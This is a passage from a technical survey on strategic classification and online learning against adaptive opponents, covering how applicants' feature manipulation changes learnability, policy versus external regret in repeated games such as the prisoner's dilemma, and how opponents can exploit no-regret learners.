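For example, with α = 1, a rule that accepts a disc of radius 0.5 has κ = 2. The people who get in fill a disc of radius 1.5, and the formula gives 2/3. The result stays below 1/α however large κ is, so movement smooths every outward bulge. Movement also sharpens inward bulges and can make a small refused region disappear.

Some rich classes, such as neural networks, are universal approximators, meaning that they can come as close as desired to any decision boundary. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld conclude that no class has this property once people can move, because no induced rule can have certain boundaries. They also show that the loss of accuracy can be as bad as in the example above. Suppose that in a plane, three people who should fail surround each person who should pass, at a very small distance. Every file within reach of the person in the middle is also within reach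 of at least one of the three. So whenever the lender correctly accepts someone, it also wrongly accepts at least one other person, and it can do no better than refuse everyone, which is wrong 25% of the time. If nobody moved, an unrestricted class would separate the two groups perfectly.

In a harsher case, people are at the whole numbers, alternating between those who should pass and those who should fail. If people can move by up to α, no rule can classify more than a fraction 0.5 + 1/⌊2α + 1⌋ of them correctly, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For α = 10, the limit is about 55%, hardly better than tossing a coin.

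These are constructed cases, so Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld also tested random data. They drew 25 points from each of two bell-shaped distributions in a plane and computed the highest accuracy any induced rule could reach on the 50 points. They repeated this 20 times for each combination of settings, with people able to move by 0.5, 1 or 2. Without movement, an unrestricted class can always classify all 50 points correctly. With movement, the highest accuracy fell as the distributions overlapped more and as people could move further. When the distributions overlapped heavily, it was still well above the accuracy of the best straight boundary, so non-linear rules kept part of their advantage.

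The experiment measures how well rules can fit 50 known points, so it overstates the damage that movement would do to a real learner. When the two clouds nearly coincide, an unrestricted class can separate them only by memorising the points, and no rule would do much better than chance on new people. So part of the accuracy lost to movement was never useful for prediction. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld themselves suggest that movement may protect a flexible model from some overfitting.

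A poor class can become more accurate when people change their features. Suppose the people who would repay are those with a true score of at least 45, and the lender's software offers only one cut-off, at 50. If nobody changes their score, the software wrongly refuses everyone from 45 up to 50. If people can add 5 points, it makes no errors. Software with an adjustable cut-off would then have no advantage, though it would have one with a passive source.

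### Training a flexible model against movement

A lender that leads has to find the rule in its class that works best once people have responded to it. This is hard when the rules are neural networks, because no simple formula describes how people will respond. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, compute the response numerically. Their program searches for the cheapest change that would raise each person's score above the acceptance level, and discards any change that costs more than acceptance is worth.

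They then train the network in two ways. The first repeatedly updates people's features, then adjusts the network to the changed data while treating those features as fixed. This resembles ordinary retraining, which moves towards a stable model. The second also calculates how a small change to the network would alter people's features, as a learner that leads should.

Geary and colleagues tested both methods on nine datasets, including bank customers and credit records, using simulated movement and a network with two hidden layers. Of the four training methods compared, the second method did best on six datasets, tied for first on one and trailed on two, which is more mixed than their claim that it consistently achieves higher accuracy. On the bank customers it got 85.5% right, against 80.8% for training that ignored movement. Some of its other wins were smaller than the margins of error.

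On the "mobile c36" dataset, the second method reached only 64.5%, while the first reached 86.0%. In theory, a learner that leads can do at least as well as one that settles on a stable model from the same class. The gap must therefore come from the search for the best network or from errors in computing how people move. A richer class can make results worse if the learner can't find the good rules in it.

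The accuracy comparison covers only networks, so it doesn't show whether a network beats a straight boundary once people change their features. In a separate test that comes closer to answering this, Geary and colleagues trained both kinds of model without allowing for such changes and counted how many people could change the decision they received. With the new search method, the share was lower for the network on seven of the nine datasets. Among the bank customers, for example, it was 12.8% for the network and 24.5% for the straight boundary.

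This is weak evidence that flexible models are harder to game. The search always finds the change that takes the least effort when the boundary is straight, but it can miss possible changes when the model is a network, so the true share of people who could game the network may be higher than reported. On one dataset of employees, an older search method found that 17.3% of people could game the network, while the new one found 15.6%, which confirms that the new method misses some.

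### The price in samples

The number of records a lender needs depends on its induced class. Zhang and Conitzer show that the usual bounds apply if the learner minimises errors after people change their features, and if the bounds use the VC dimension of the induced class instead of that of the original class. A lender that uses structural risk minimisation should therefore base each class's allowance on the VC dimension of its induced class.

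*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) defines a more general measure, the strategic VC dimension, which also covers people who want approval to different degrees or would rather be refused. It is the largest number of people for whom the rules in a class can produce every possible pattern of decisions, once people have changed their features in response to each rule. If everyone wants approval equally, it equals the VC dimension of the induced class.

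For straight boundaries with p features, the ordinary dimension is p + 1. Sundaram and colleagues prove that if a given change is equally hard for everyone, the strategic dimension is never higher than this, and is lower by one for each independent direction in which people can change their features freely. With ten features, three of which anyone can fake freely, it is 8 instead of 11. Those three features don't help the lender, but including them doesn't increase the number of records it needs.

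If costs differ from person to person, the strategic dimension of straight boundaries can be infinite even with two features. In the proof, Sundaram and colleagues place a point on a circle for every possible pattern of decisions. They choose each person's costs so that she can reach only the points whose patterns approve her and the area between them. A straight boundary that separates one point from the rest then approves exactly the people approved in that point's pattern. This works for any number of people, so no number of records is enough to learn under every distribution.

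#### A limited number of moves

Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, find a much milder effect when each person can switch to at most k other files. If the original class has VC dimension d, the induced class has VC dimension at most of order d·log(kd).

Their proof counts labelings. Between them, n people can submit at most n(k + 1) different files, and their decisions depend only on how the rule treats those files. A class of dimension d can label that many files in at most about (e·n(k + 1)/d)^d ways. To produce every pattern of decisions for n people, it would need 2ⁿ ways, so

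2ⁿ ≤ (e·n(k + 1)/d)^d.

The left side of the inequality grows much faster with n than the right, which limits n. For d = 5, it allows at most 39 people when each has 10 possible moves and 76 when each has 1,000, so multiplying the number of moves by a hundred less than doubles the bound. Cohen and colleagues also construct classes whose dimension rises to d·log k, so some increase is unavoidable.

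#### When a simple class becomes unlearnable

The bound gives no limit when people can choose any value within some distance, because k is then infinite. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld conjectured that a learnable class would stay learnable in this case if the cost of a change depends only on its size and direction. Filmus and colleagues disproved this with a class on the number line whose VC dimension is 1. Its induced class has infinite VC dimension, however short the distance people can move.

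In a two-person version of the construction, each rule accepts at most two exact numbers, and each person can change their number by up to 1/3. One person starts at 4/3 and can reach any number from 1 to 5/3. The other starts at 7/3 and can reach any number from 2 to 8/3.

| The rule accepts only | Person at 4/3 | Person at 7/3 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | refused | refused |
| 1.1 | accepted | refused |
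| 2.01 | refused | accepted |
| 1.11 and 2.11 | accepted | accepted |

All four patterns of decisions occur, so the induced class has dimension 2. The original class has dimension 1, because no two rules accept the same number. To label two numbers in every way, the class would need one rule that accepts both and another that accepts only the first, so two rules would accept the first.

For n people, Filmus and colleagues use 2ⁿ rules, one for each possible group of people to accept. Each rule accepts numbers whose digits after the decimal point encode its group, so no two rules accept the same number. If nobody moves, a learner can identify the rule from one accepted number. When people move, the learner sees only that a person near 1 should be accepted, which is true of half the rules and gives no information about the person near 2.

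A lender could therefore keep adding rules to such a class, and the number of records it needs would grow without limit even though the class's ordinary VC dimension never rose above 1.

The construction needs rules that accept isolated numbers with coded digits, and no lender would use such rules. Filmus and colleagues show that the problem can't occur if fixed formulas describe both the rules and the possible moves. The formulas may use addition, multiplication, exponentials, comparisons and phrases such as "there is a number such that", and a rule's formula may have k adjustable parameters. These conditions cover polynomial boundaries, decision trees and common neural networks.

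A person gets in if she can reach some file y that the rule accepts. The proof therefore takes the formula for which files she can reach and the formula for which files the rule accepts, and combines them into "there is a y such that both hold". This is a formula for the induced rule, with the same k parameters. By an earlier theorem in mathematical logic, such a formula can label m people in at most C·mᵏ ways, for some constant C. Since 2ᵐ exceeds this for large m, the VC dimension of the induced class is finite. The same argument covers costs that differ between people, provided that a formula describes how they differ. One example is a straight boundary where people with more resources can move further. The VC dimension is finite in this case, although Sundaram and colleagues found that it can be infinite when the differences are arbitrary.

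A finite dimension may still be very large. If the formulas use only polynomials and no "there is" phrases, the bound is of order k²·l·log D, where k is the number of parameters, l is the number of features, and D measures the length and degree of the formulas. For a model with a million parameters, k² alone is a trillion. The result shows that such a model is learnable in principle, but a lender can't work out from it how many records to collect.

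#### When movement makes a rich class cheaper

Movement can also reduce the number of records a class needs. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld describe a class of infinite VC dimension in which each rule rejects small discs around some set of grid points and accepts everything else. If everyone inside a disc can step out of it, all of these rules accept everybody, so the induced class contains a single rule and has dimension zero. But they show that the dimension can't fall if it is finite to begin with and the class still contains each rule after the rule's inputs are stretched or shrunk. Polynomials and most neural networks meet this condition, so a lender can't expect movement to lower the worst-case number of records they need.

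How rich the class remains depends on which applicants can imitate which others. Suppose, as in one of Zhang and Conitzer's examples, that applicants can understate their savings but not overstate them. No rule can then accept the poorer of two applicants and refuse the richer, because the richer would submit the lower figure. Whatever class the lender starts with, the induced rules are all cut-offs on savings, so their VC dimension is at most 1.

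In *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, Lechner and Urner (2022) instead change the learner's loss so that it also counts an error whenever the rule rejects someone with her true features and she could get accepted by changing them, even if she deserves to be accepted. Every class of finite VC dimension remains learnable under this loss if the learner may choose a rule from outside the class.

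Avoiding such cases altogether can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose people sit at the whole numbers and can move one step either way. If a rule accepts 7, it must also accept 6 and 8 so that nobody there has a reason to move, then 5 and 9 for the same reason, and so on. The only rules that give nobody a reason to move are therefore the one that accepts everyone and the one that accepts no one.

### Features that people can fake

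A lender often enlarges its class by using more features, and some may be easy to fake. The 23% drop in predictive performance in Björkegren and colleagues' Kenyan experiment was for standard methods, which ignored how people would react to the rule, so it doesn't show how useful phone data would be to a lender that planned for this. The researchers also tested a method that accounted for how hard each habit was to change, and it did better than the standard methods when participants knew the rule.

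Economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik explain in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that a decision-maker should commit to giving features that people can fake less weight than the data seem to justify. A higher weight gives people more reason to fake them, which makes the data less informative.

A small example shows the size of the effect. A lender wants to predict each applicant's ability to repay, η, which has mean 0 and variance 1. An income score z equals η plus independent noise of variance 1, and nobody can fake it. A phone score x would equal η if people behaved naturally. But if the lender predicts az + bx, people raise their phone scores in proportion to b, and

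x = η + kbγ,

where γ is a person's talent for faking, also with mean 0 and variance 1 and unrelated to the other quantities. (If everyone faked by the same amount, the lender could simply subtract it. The harm comes from the differences between people.) The lender's mean squared error is

(a + b − 1)² + a² + k²b⁴.

The poorer class uses only the income score, so b = 0. Its best weight is a = 0.5, and its error is 0.5. The richer class uses both scores.

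| Effect of faking, k | Income score only | Both scores, lender leads | Both scores, Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

The phone score helps in every row, but by less when people fake more. With k = 1, a lender that leads gives the score a weight of 0.5. The best-fitting weight on the resulting data would be 0.67, so a lender that refitted would have reason to raise the weight. Raising it would encourage more faking, and at the Nash equilibrium the weight is 0.59 and the error is higher than when the lender leads.

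The extra feature can't hurt the lender in this example, even without commitment, because faking it leaves the income score as informative as before. A lender that couldn't commit might do better without phone records if reading them led people to hide their income as well, or drove reliable borrowers away.

### When moving is real improvement

The analysis so far assumes that people change their files without changing what the files are supposed to measure. Cohen and colleagues describe the usual distinction between gaming, such as cheating in an exam, and improving, such as studying for it. If a lender rewards people for paying down their debts, some of those who respond will become better borrowers.

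This can remove the 25% limit in the earlier example. Suppose that anyone who moves to a score between −0.5 and 0.5 really becomes able to repay. If the lender accepts exactly those scores, everyone with a true score between −1.5 and 1.5 gets a loan and repays it, and the lender makes no errors. If the same people only faked their scores, half of all decisions would be wrong.

In a more realistic, intermediate case, suppose a share q of the unqualified people who move become able to repay. If the lender accepts only a score of exactly 0, everyone between −1 and 1 moves there, and half of them were already qualified. The error rate is 0.25(1 − q), so any real improvement brings it below 25%. But this rule makes nearly every qualified person change her score to get a loan she already deserved. The lender's loss does not include that burden, although Lechner and Urner's loss counts such people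 as errors.

Improvement doesn't always make learning easier. Filmus and colleagues cite a study of people whose true labels change when they change their features, and there too a class of finite VC dimension can't be learned. A lender often can't tell from a file whether the change it has caused is a real improvement. A larger balance may mean that the applicant has saved more or that she has borrowed from a relative for a week, and the lender will learn which only when the loan falls due.

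## Opponents who answer round by round

So far each applicant has faced one published rule. When decisions come one after another, an opponent can see each of the learner's answers before choosing its next move, and can punish or reward the learner for earlier answers.

### How many mistakes a source can force

Suppose a lender approves everyone whose score is at least a, where the cut-off a is a whole number from 1 to 1,024. One of these cut-offs is always right, but the lender doesn't know which. It decides on each applicant in turn and then learns whether that person would have repaid.

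A hostile source first sends an applicant with a score of 512, who passes half of the cut-offs and fails the other half. If the lender approves, the applicant defaults, which rules out cut-offs 1 to 512. The next applicant has a score of 768, which splits the remaining cut-offs in half, and the source again makes the lender's prediction wrong. After ten applicants, the one remaining cut-off fits every outcome, but the lender has been wrong every time.

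The Littlestone dimension of a class is the largest number of mistakes that a source can force in this way on every deterministic learner while some rule in the class remains correct. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) gives the standard recursive definition. A class with one rule has dimension 0. A class has dimension at least d + 1 if some example divides its rules into two groups, those that answer yes and those that answer no, each with dimension at least d. For cut-offs, the best division is in the middle, so the dimension is the number of times one can halve the class. It is 10 for 1,024 cut-offs and 20 for about a million. If the cut-off can be any real number, the halving can continue forever and the dimension is infinite.

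Each of these classes has VC dimension 1, because no cut-off approves a lower score and refuses a higher one. *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (2017) states that every class has a Littlestone dimension of at least its VC dimension and at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules in it.

Nick Littlestone showed in 1988 that a learner can always limit its mistakes to this number. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) recounts that his Standard Optimal Algorithm makes no more mistakes than the source can force. For each applicant, it groups the rules that are still possible by the answer they give, then chooses the answer whose group has the higher Littlestone dimension. If that answer is wrong, the remaining group has a lower dimension than the class had before, so a class of dimension 10 allows at most ten mistakes.

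The lender can make far fewer mistakes when applicants arrive at random. Suppose scores are independent draws from one distribution, any real number can be the right cut-off, and the lender approves only scores at least as high as the lowest score of any applicant known to repay. It misjudges the t-th applicant only if that person has the lowest repaying score so far, which has a probability of at most 1/t. Over a million applicants, the lender therefore makes at most about 14 mistakes on average, while a source that keeps halving the range of possible cut-offs can force a million.

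The source's reactions to the lender explain only part of this difference. A source that ignores the lender can toss a coin for each outcome and then send the next score from the middle of the remaining range. Even a lender that randomises will misjudge half of these applicants on average. Most of the errors therefore come from the source's freedom to choose each score based on earlier outcomes. Watching the lender's answers at most doubles the number of errors.

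The extra mistakes are also no reason for a lender to avoid the larger class. They arise because the source has more possible cut-offs to keep consistent with its answers. A lender that adds a million cut-offs to the original 1,024 can use prior weights, as the Bayesian mixture did, to limit the extra mistakes when one of the originals is right. Suppose it divides half of the total weight equally among the original cut-offs, spreads the rest over the new ones, and follows the weighted majority of the cut-offs that have made no errors. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, so the lender makes at most 11 mistakes if an original cut-off is right, one more than with the original class alone.

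A large number of rules doesn't always help the source. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* gives the example of rules that each accept exactly one number. There are infinitely many, but a learner that rejects every number until its first mistake learns the rule from that mistake, so the Littlestone dimension is 1. But *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (Dharangutte and Sanyal, 2026) points out that the dimensions of independent parts of a class add up. If the lender has a separate cut-off for each of five regions, and each cut-off has 1,024 possible values, a source can force 50 mistakes.

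The task is harder when applicants can also alter their files, and how much harder depends on whether the lender sees each true file before choosing a rule. Cohen and colleagues extend their analysis of people with at most k possible moves to this setting. For a class of Littlestone dimension d, a lender that sees the true file first can keep its mistakes to order d·log k. If it has to choose the rule first, the bound for deterministic learners is of order d·k. With 1,000 possible moves, d is multiplied by about 10 in the first case and by 1,000 in the second.

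### Sources that cannot aim precisely

Even a class as simple as cut-offs has infinite Littlestone dimension, which researchers usually read as bad news, as *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) notes. But the halving attack requires great precision. After 20 rounds on scores between 0 and 1, the source has to pick a score from an interval less than a millionth wide.

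*Online Learning* (2011) proposed studying sources whose choices include some random disturbance. In the later version, the source picks a distribution for each example instead of the example itself, and no region may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform draw. A smaller σ lets the source concentrate its choices on a smaller region. With σ = 0.01, a source that has halved the range ten times has at most about a 10% chance of landing in the remaining interval. After twenty halvings, the chance is below 0.01%.

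Sources that fix all their distributions in advance were easier to analyse than those that adapt. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) shows that adaptation can destroy the property on which the usual proofs rely, that every rule's average error stays close to its expected error. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, found a way round this. They prove that for a class of VC dimension d, some learner has external regret over T rounds of order

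√( T·d·ln(T/(dσ)) ) + d·ln(T/(dσ)),

ignoring further logarithmic factors, even if the source knows the algorithm and has seen every earlier answer.

The proof compares the source's choice in each round with a selection from roughly 1/σ uniform random points. With high probability, every point the source sends over T rounds lies in one large pool of such points. The pool is independent of the learner, so the VC dimension limits how differently the rules can behave on it. A learner prepared for the whole pool can therefore handle whatever the source picks from it.

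A better-aimed source raises the bound only modestly. With a single cut-off and a million rounds, lowering σ from 1, where scores are uniformly random, to 0.01 raises the first term by about 15%. Even lowering σ from 1 to 0.000001 raises it by only 41%. Haghtalab and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound for some classes, so a learner cannot generally do much better.

The result covers a source that adapts but can't choose exact features, so it doesn't apply to a fraud ring that can choose the exact values in the files it submits. It also bounds only external regret, which doesn't measure whether the source would have sent easier examples if the learner had played differently.

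### Comparing with what would have happened

Let X₁, …, X_t be the learner's actions up to round t, and let f_t(X₁, …, X_t) be its loss in that round. The loss depends on earlier actions because the opponent remembers them. External regret is the expected value of

Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t) − Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y)

for the fixed action y that makes it largest. The second sum keeps the learner's actual history and changes only the current action. It describes an impossible situation in which the opponent responds to X₁, X₂ and so on while the learner secretly plays y in every round.

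Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that a learner could keep its external regret low by repeating an action that provokes the opponent into making every option as bad as possible in the next round.

They define policy regret instead as the expected value of

Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t) − Σ f_t(y, …, y),

again for the y that makes it largest. The second sum is now the loss that the learner would have had by playing y from the first round, including everything the opponent would have done in response. If the opponent ignores the learner's past actions, the two measures are the same.

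### Cooperation against tit-for-tat

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how far the two measures can diverge. In every round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move.

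Against tit-for-tat, a learner whose class contains only "cooperate" gets 3 in every round. If the class also contains "defect" and the learner minimises external regret, it ends up with about 1 a round. Whatever the opponent does in a given round, defecting gets the learner more in that round, 5 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. Every round of cooperation therefore adds at least 1 to the learner's external regret. The learner can keep that regret low only by almost always defecting, and tit-for-tat then defects too.

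| Learner's play against tit-for-tat | Average payoff | External regret per round | Policy regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| always cooperate | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| alternate | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| always defect | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The figures are for long games. Over T rounds, constant defection earns T + 4, because the opponent cooperates once before it retaliates, and constant cooperation earns 3T.

The larger class does help the learner on the data it provokes. Against an opponent that keeps defecting, the old rule would earn 0 and the new one earns 1. But the old rule earned 3 before the opponent reacted, so the learner is now 2 a round worse off.

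The learner's choice is due as much to its objective as to the extra option. If the same learner minimises policy regret, it compares 3T for always cooperating with T + 4 for always defecting, and cooperates. Some additions to the class are also better than others. The learner could use tit-for-tat, which is a rule rather than a fixed action. Unlike any fixed action, it does well against both another tit-for-tat player and someone who always defects. It earns 3 a round against the first, and against the second it loses only one point over the whole game compared with defecting from the start.

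*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) extends policy regret to comparisons with such history-dependent strategies, which may also change over time. In its example, the payoffs for joint cooperation and joint defection are one-fifth of those above. Two tit-for-tat players each earn 0.6 a round and have low regret by the new measure, although their external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The new measure is harder to minimise because the loss is no longer a convex function of the strategy, so one of the paper's methods minimises a simplified version at each step. In experiments, minimising these forms of regret could lead players to more cooperative results in games such as the stag hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but either can safely catch a hare alone.

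Researchers noticed the problem with external regret well before there was a standard alternative. In *How to Combine Expert (and Novice) Advice When Actions Impact the Environment?*, de Farias and Megiddo (2003) proposed an algorithm that accounts for how its actions affect the opponent later. Under certain conditions, it does as well in the long run as the best available expert, and it can induce cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where earlier expert algorithms settle on defection. According to Arora, Dekel and Tewari, the analysis in a later version of that work assumes that the learner can find the true value of any fixed action at any time by repeating it for long enough.

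### Opponents that never forget

Some opponents violate that assumption. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no learner can keep its policy regret low against every opponent with unlimited memory. In the proof, the opponent picks an action y that the learner plays in the first round with some probability p. If the learner plays y, its loss is 1 in every later round, whatever it does; otherwise its loss is 0. The learner loses p per round on average, while any fixed action other than y would have lost nothing. The learner's external regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in any given round.

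With two actions, the opponent can always choose y so that p is at least one half. The learner would have lost nothing if its class lacked y, and every time if its class contained only y. Enlarging the class can therefore do permanent harm or permanent good here, and the learner cannot find out which without taking the risk.

*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about partners who need not be hostile. In its example, a player who doesn't know which of two strategies her partner follows can do no better than pick between two actions at random. Her expected payoff is 1.5 per round, compared with 2 for the right choice.

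### Opponents with short memories

Learning becomes possible again if the opponent has limited memory, so that the loss in each round depends only on the current action and the previous m actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari take any algorithm with low external regret and run it in batches. The algorithm picks an action, repeats it for τ rounds, and receives only the average loss for the batch.

With batches of 100 rounds, the method recovers cooperation against tit-for-tat. A batch of cooperation that follows defection earns 0 in the first round and 3 in each of the other 99, an average of 2.97. A batch of defection that follows cooperation averages 1.04. The algorithm still minimises external regret, but over whole batches, so each action's result includes the opponent's response.

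The cost comes from two sides. If the original algorithm's external regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the batched version's policy regret is at most

τ·R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the original algorithm's regret over T/τ batches, multiplied by τ because each batch lasts τ rounds. The second covers the m rounds at the start of each batch in which the opponent still remembers the previous batch's action. The last covers an incomplete batch at the end. Longer batches increase the first term and reduce the second. If R(J) grows as J^q, the best batch length gives policy regret of order T^(1/(2−q)). For a standard algorithm with q = ½, that is T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, this is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the algorithm's original regret.

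Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, show that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general, even when m = 1 and the learner sees the loss of every current action. In their construction, the main part of each loss depends on the previous action, and switching actions adds a penalty. The previous action is already fixed when the losses appear, so the learner never learns what the losses would have been after a different one. Their lower bound on regret, T^(2/3)/(500 log₂ T), is only about 1 for a million rounds, so it establishes how regret grows in very long games but gives little information about shorter ones.

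If policy regret per round falls to zero, the learner's average loss approaches what it would have been had the learner always played the best fixed action in its class, with the opponent responding to that action. Adding actions to the class can't raise this benchmark loss. A larger class therefore doesn't hurt such a learner in the long run, just as it doesn't hurt a learner that leads, provided the opponent reacts to what the learner does and not to which actions are in its class.

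*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) obtains a faster rate for a broad set of games in which neither player sees the full state of the world. An example might be a security system that sees only some of an attacker's activity. Over T episodes, the learner's policy regret against the best policy in a fixed class grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. Policies in the class may use everything observed so far in the episode.

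This is consistent with the T^(2/3) limit, because Arora's opponent follows one response rule throughout, while Feng and Loh let the losses change arbitrarily from round to round. The learner can estimate a fixed response rule. The algorithm keeps a set of models of the world and the opponent that fit the data, and picks the policy that looks best under the most favourable of them. It keeps that policy for an epoch, which ends early if the model no longer fits the data. Because the algorithm rarely changes policy, the opponent's memory adds only a term of order mH·log T to the regret, where H is the number of steps in an episode.

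A richer class can still increase regret. Arora proves that regret must grow at least as √(d·T) in some games, where d measures the complexity of the models the learner has to consider. The theorem also assumes that the opponent's behaviour varies smoothly with the learner's policy and that the learner's observations reveal enough about the hidden state. The smoothness assumption excludes a partner who tolerates defection up to 10% of the time and retaliates in full beyond that. In an extension, the opponent may remember everything as long as the influence of old episodes fades geometrically.

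### When the two kinds of regret conflict

Low policy regret does not imply low external regret, although it seems the more demanding standard. A learner that always cooperates against tit-for-tat has no policy regret but an external regret of 2 a round. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) claim in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that in some settings no sequence of actions can do well by both measures.

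In their example, the learner earns nothing if its previous two actions were different. If they were the same, it earns ½ for repeating that action and 1 for switching. Repeating one action forever earns ½ per round and has no policy regret, but its external regret is ½ per round because switching in any given round would have earned 1. Strict alternation has no external regret, because every action earns nothing in every round, but its policy regret is ½ per round.

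With these payoffs, however, a learner can keep both kinds of regret low by playing each action twice in turn. It earns 1 and 0 alternately, or ½ on average, and no fixed action looks better by either measure. If the reward for switching is 0.9 instead of 1, this pattern averages only 0.45, and a learner with low policy regret has to switch very rarely. With two actions, one of them will then look better in hindsight by at least 0.2 a round, so external regret will be high. The two measures can therefore be incompatible, as claimed, but the example needs this adjustment.

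The paper also proves that the conflict disappears when both players use stable algorithms with low external regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the opponent's last few moves makes little difference to what it does next. Exponential weighting is stable, but tit-for-tat is not, because changing the opponent's last move reverses its next one.

Low policy regret guarantees little against a stable opponent. Two players using exponential weighting in the prisoner's dilemma end up defecting and earn 1 each. Neither has much policy regret, because a few rounds of cooperation would barely have changed the other's behaviour. Liu and colleagues object to earlier definitions partly for this reason. Assuming that the opponent is insensitive to recent play excludes much of the reaction that policy regret should capture, and an early move can influence an opponent for far longer than a fixed number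 of rounds.

### Exploiting the learning algorithm

An opponent who knows how the learner learns can exploit that process as well as respond to the learner's moves. For example, a fraud ring that repays small loans before defaulting on large ones relies on the lender giving weight to an outdated record. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* analyses this kind of exploitation in repeated games.

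The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which is what the opponent could get by committing to a fixed mixture of moves and letting the learner choose its best response. Under a mild condition on the game, the opponent can always get at least nearly this much per round from a learner with low external regret, because such a learner eventually finds its best response to a fixed mixture. Whether the opponent can get more depends on the learner's algorithm.

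Many standard algorithms, including exponential weighting, are mean-based, meaning they almost always play an action whose total payoff so far is close to the highest. The paper uses a game like the following to show how an opponent can exploit this. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff, then the learner's.

| Opponent's move | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
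| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle. The most the opponent can get by committing is 0.

Suppose instead that the opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. During the first half, Left does slightly better than the other actions, so the learner plays Left and the opponent gets 0. By then the learner's totals are 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. When the opponent changes to Bottom, Left's total falls below zero within six rounds. Middle is now the best action, but its total takes the whole second half to recover. The learner therefore plays Right almost until the end, and the opponent averages about 0.99 a round.

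The learner has almost no external regret, since no fixed action would have earned more than 0 over the whole game. Yet it played Right in about 494 rounds where Middle would have earned 1 per round.

A larger class made this exploitation possible. The paper proves that an opponent can't beat the Stackelberg value if the learner has only two actions and low external regret. If the learner had only Middle and Right, the opponent's limit would be 0, and it would lose 2 a round by playing Top to spoil Middle's record, because the learner would respond with Right. When Left is also available, the learner plays Left during those rounds, so the opponent loses nothing.

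In this game the extra action increases the opponent's gains, while the learner's total stays near zero. In a zero-sum game, low external regret is enough to hold the opponent to the Stackelberg value, so the danger again arises in games where the players' interests partly overlap. Auctions are one example. The paper cites earlier work in which a seller earns more from a mean-based buyer than the best single auction would bring.

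### A larger set of alternatives

The remedy is to compare the learner with a larger set of alternatives, without changing its actions. Swap regret measures how much the learner could have gained by applying a replacement rule to its past play, such as "whenever I played Right, play Middle instead, and leave the rest unchanged". With three actions, external regret compares the learner with 3 alternatives and swap regret with 27, because each action can have any of three replacements. In the game above, the learner's swap regret is nearly 0.5 per round.

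Low swap regret limits the opponent to the Stackelberg value. We can see why by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the opponent used some average mixture of Top and Bottom. If swap regret is low, Right must be close to a best response to that mixture, since otherwise the learner would clearly have gained by replacing it with another action. The opponent therefore did no better in those rounds than it could have by committing to the mixture, which by definition yields at most the Stackelberg value. The same holds for each of the learner's other actions, and so for the whole game.

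*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that low swap regret is also necessary for an algorithm to be safe in every game, though an algorithm without it may be safe in a particular game. If an algorithm can have swap regret of R over T rounds, there is a game in which an opponent can get R/2 more from it than T times the Stackelberg value.

The larger comparison set can increase regret. N actions allow N^N replacement rules, and the logarithm of that number is N·ln N, compared with ln N for fixed actions. If regret grows with the square root of this logarithm, as in the expert bound, it would be about three times as high with ten actions. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) also gives a game in which the protection improves slowly, because the opponent's payoff approaches the Stackelberg value very slowly as swap regret vanishes. It adds that learners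 need still stronger guarantees in games where players have private information or make several moves in sequence.

Swap regret does not restore cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. It takes the opponent's moves as given, and defecting is better than cooperating against each of them, so a learner with low swap regret defects against tit-for-tat. An opponent who commits first can get only 1 from such a learner, so the theorem limits the opponent to 1 a round. The learner also gets 1, though both could have had 3 by cooperating. Arora, Dekel and Tewari also define a policy version of swap regret, which accounts for the opponent's responses to the replaced actions. Their batching method works for this version if the opponent's memory is limited.

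## Rivals who respond to what the learner believes or can do

Removing actions from a learner's class can help the learner by ruling out moves that its opponents would punish. A false belief can have the same effect, because a firm that misjudges its market may keep producing an amount that a better-informed firm would abandon. A learner with a misspecified model, whose class excludes the true data-generating process, can therefore earn more than one with a correct model if its rivals respond in a way that benefits it.

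### A firm that misjudges its market

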